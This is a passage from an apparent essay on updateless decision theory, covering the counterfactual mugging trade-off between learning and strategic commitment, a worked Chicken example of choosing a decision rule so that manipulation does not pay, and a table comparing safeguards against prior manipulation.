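Soto doubts that any such procedure can work in general, because the benefit an agent gets from learning something may come with a loss of strategic advantage. In Soto's version of the mugging, the prize is $1,000, and the "coin" can be the parity of the trillionth digit of π. An agent that doesn't know the digit expects to gain $450 by being disposed to pay. If it works out the digit and acts on the result, it gives up that expected gain, but knowing the digit might be worth more in another situation. If the digit mattered only in a television quiz, the agent could commit to working it out for the quiz and then forgetting it. But an agent usually can't foresee when information will be useful or who might exploit its reaction to it.

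The agent also cannot learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* likewise uses updateless theories to argue that extreme consistency can conflict with learning.

Soto applied this to Demski's proposal. An agent that updates only on which prior it endorses is still updating on a fact about the world, and somebody might punish it for that too. No general test can identify the safe updates in advance. Demski was willing to assume there are no such punishers when proving clean results, provided that the theory also works tolerably well when they exist. Demski added that an agent can pay Omega some of the time and keep part of the benefit. Soto answered that the dilemma is just as severe for each single decision, and Demski saw no conflict between the two points.

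They do seem compatible. Suppose that an agent is willing to pay in only ten of the hundred weeks in which Omega asks about the same toss. Before the toss, this policy has an expected value of $49,500, compared with $495,000 for full updatelessness, but it limits the agent's loss to $1,000 if the coin lands tails. The agent still faces Soto's trade-off and has only chosen a point on it.

Soto would rather study the priors that people actually have and the situations they are likely to face. It is sensible to design reconstruction rules with the same focus. The frauds, insurers and reckless drivers that an agent is likely to meet can find a rule hard to manipulate even if some imaginable opponent could defeat it.

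### Making manipulation unprofitable

A commenter on Soto's essay suggested choosing your decision rule strategically, so that other people do best by acting as you want. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to play Chicken for them. Alice's program first proposes an arrangement she considers fair. If Bob's program rejects it, hers keeps his expected payoff slightly below what the arrangement would have given him and, within that limit, gets her the highest payoff it can.

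Give both drivers Alice's payoffs of 0 for winning, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each of them −0.5 on average. If Bob insists on daring, Alice's program dares back 6% of the time. That leaves Bob with −0.6, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. It leaves Alice with

0.06 × (−10) + 0.94 × (−1) = −1.54

If a fraction p of drivers dare whatever she does and the rest accept the coin toss, her policy is worth

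−0.5(1 − p) − 1.54p = −0.5 − 1.04p

This is better than always giving way as long as p is below about 48%. The limit was 10% when her only alternative was always to dare, so an opponent who wants her to give way now has to distort her prior much more. At p = 30%, for example, she gets −0.81 on average, compared with −1 for giving way and −3 for always daring. Equal weights are still a bad rule because they put p at 50%, just high enough to make her give way.

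If Bob simply responds to her policy, Alice could be greedier. She could dare back 11% of the time, which would leave him with −1.1, so he would rather swerve every time. But if Bob's program follows the same principle as hers, it will treat that as an unfair demand and punish it.

Soto replied that the plan depends on the two players' priors about each other. Bob might have his own idea of fairness and punish anyone whose idea is too different. If Alice and Bob each think they should win six times out of ten, each program will treat the other driver as a bully. Soto also asked why Alice should risk a crash after learning that Bob has already committed to daring. She has to be updateless enough to carry out the threat, so she still needs a prior to judge it by.

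The same approach works against frauds, who stay away if an agent pays too rarely to cover their costs. But it doesn't stop an agent from choosing a prior that serves its own interests. The table shows how well each safeguard works against four kinds of manipulation.

| Safeguard | Agent picks a prior to suit itself | Opponent raises a new possibility | Claimant lies about what would have happened | Somebody relists the possibilities |
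|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the rule early | Prevents it in later cases | Little help | Little help | Helps if the weights don't depend on the list |
| Use one objective prior | Prevents it if the prior is known | Prevents it if the prior is known | Prevents it if the prior is known | Prevents it if the prior is known |
| Discount interested parties | Helps if the agent includes itself | Helps, but weakens true warnings | Helps, but turns away honest claimants | Helps if the agent knows who made the list |
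| Reserve weight for surprises | No help | Limits the effect | No help | Helps only within the reserve |
| Wait for all priors to agree | Depends on the default act | Helps if the default is the old plan | Helps if the default is to refuse | Helps if the default is the old plan |
| Eventual Learning | No help | No help | Ends repeated demands about one toss | No help |
| *Geometric UDT* | Little help | One hypothesis can block every gain | Helps if heads and tails are separate hypotheses | Vulnerable to how somebody divides the prior |
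| Choose the decision rule strategically | No help | Makes it less profitable | Deters frauds | Larger distortions needed |
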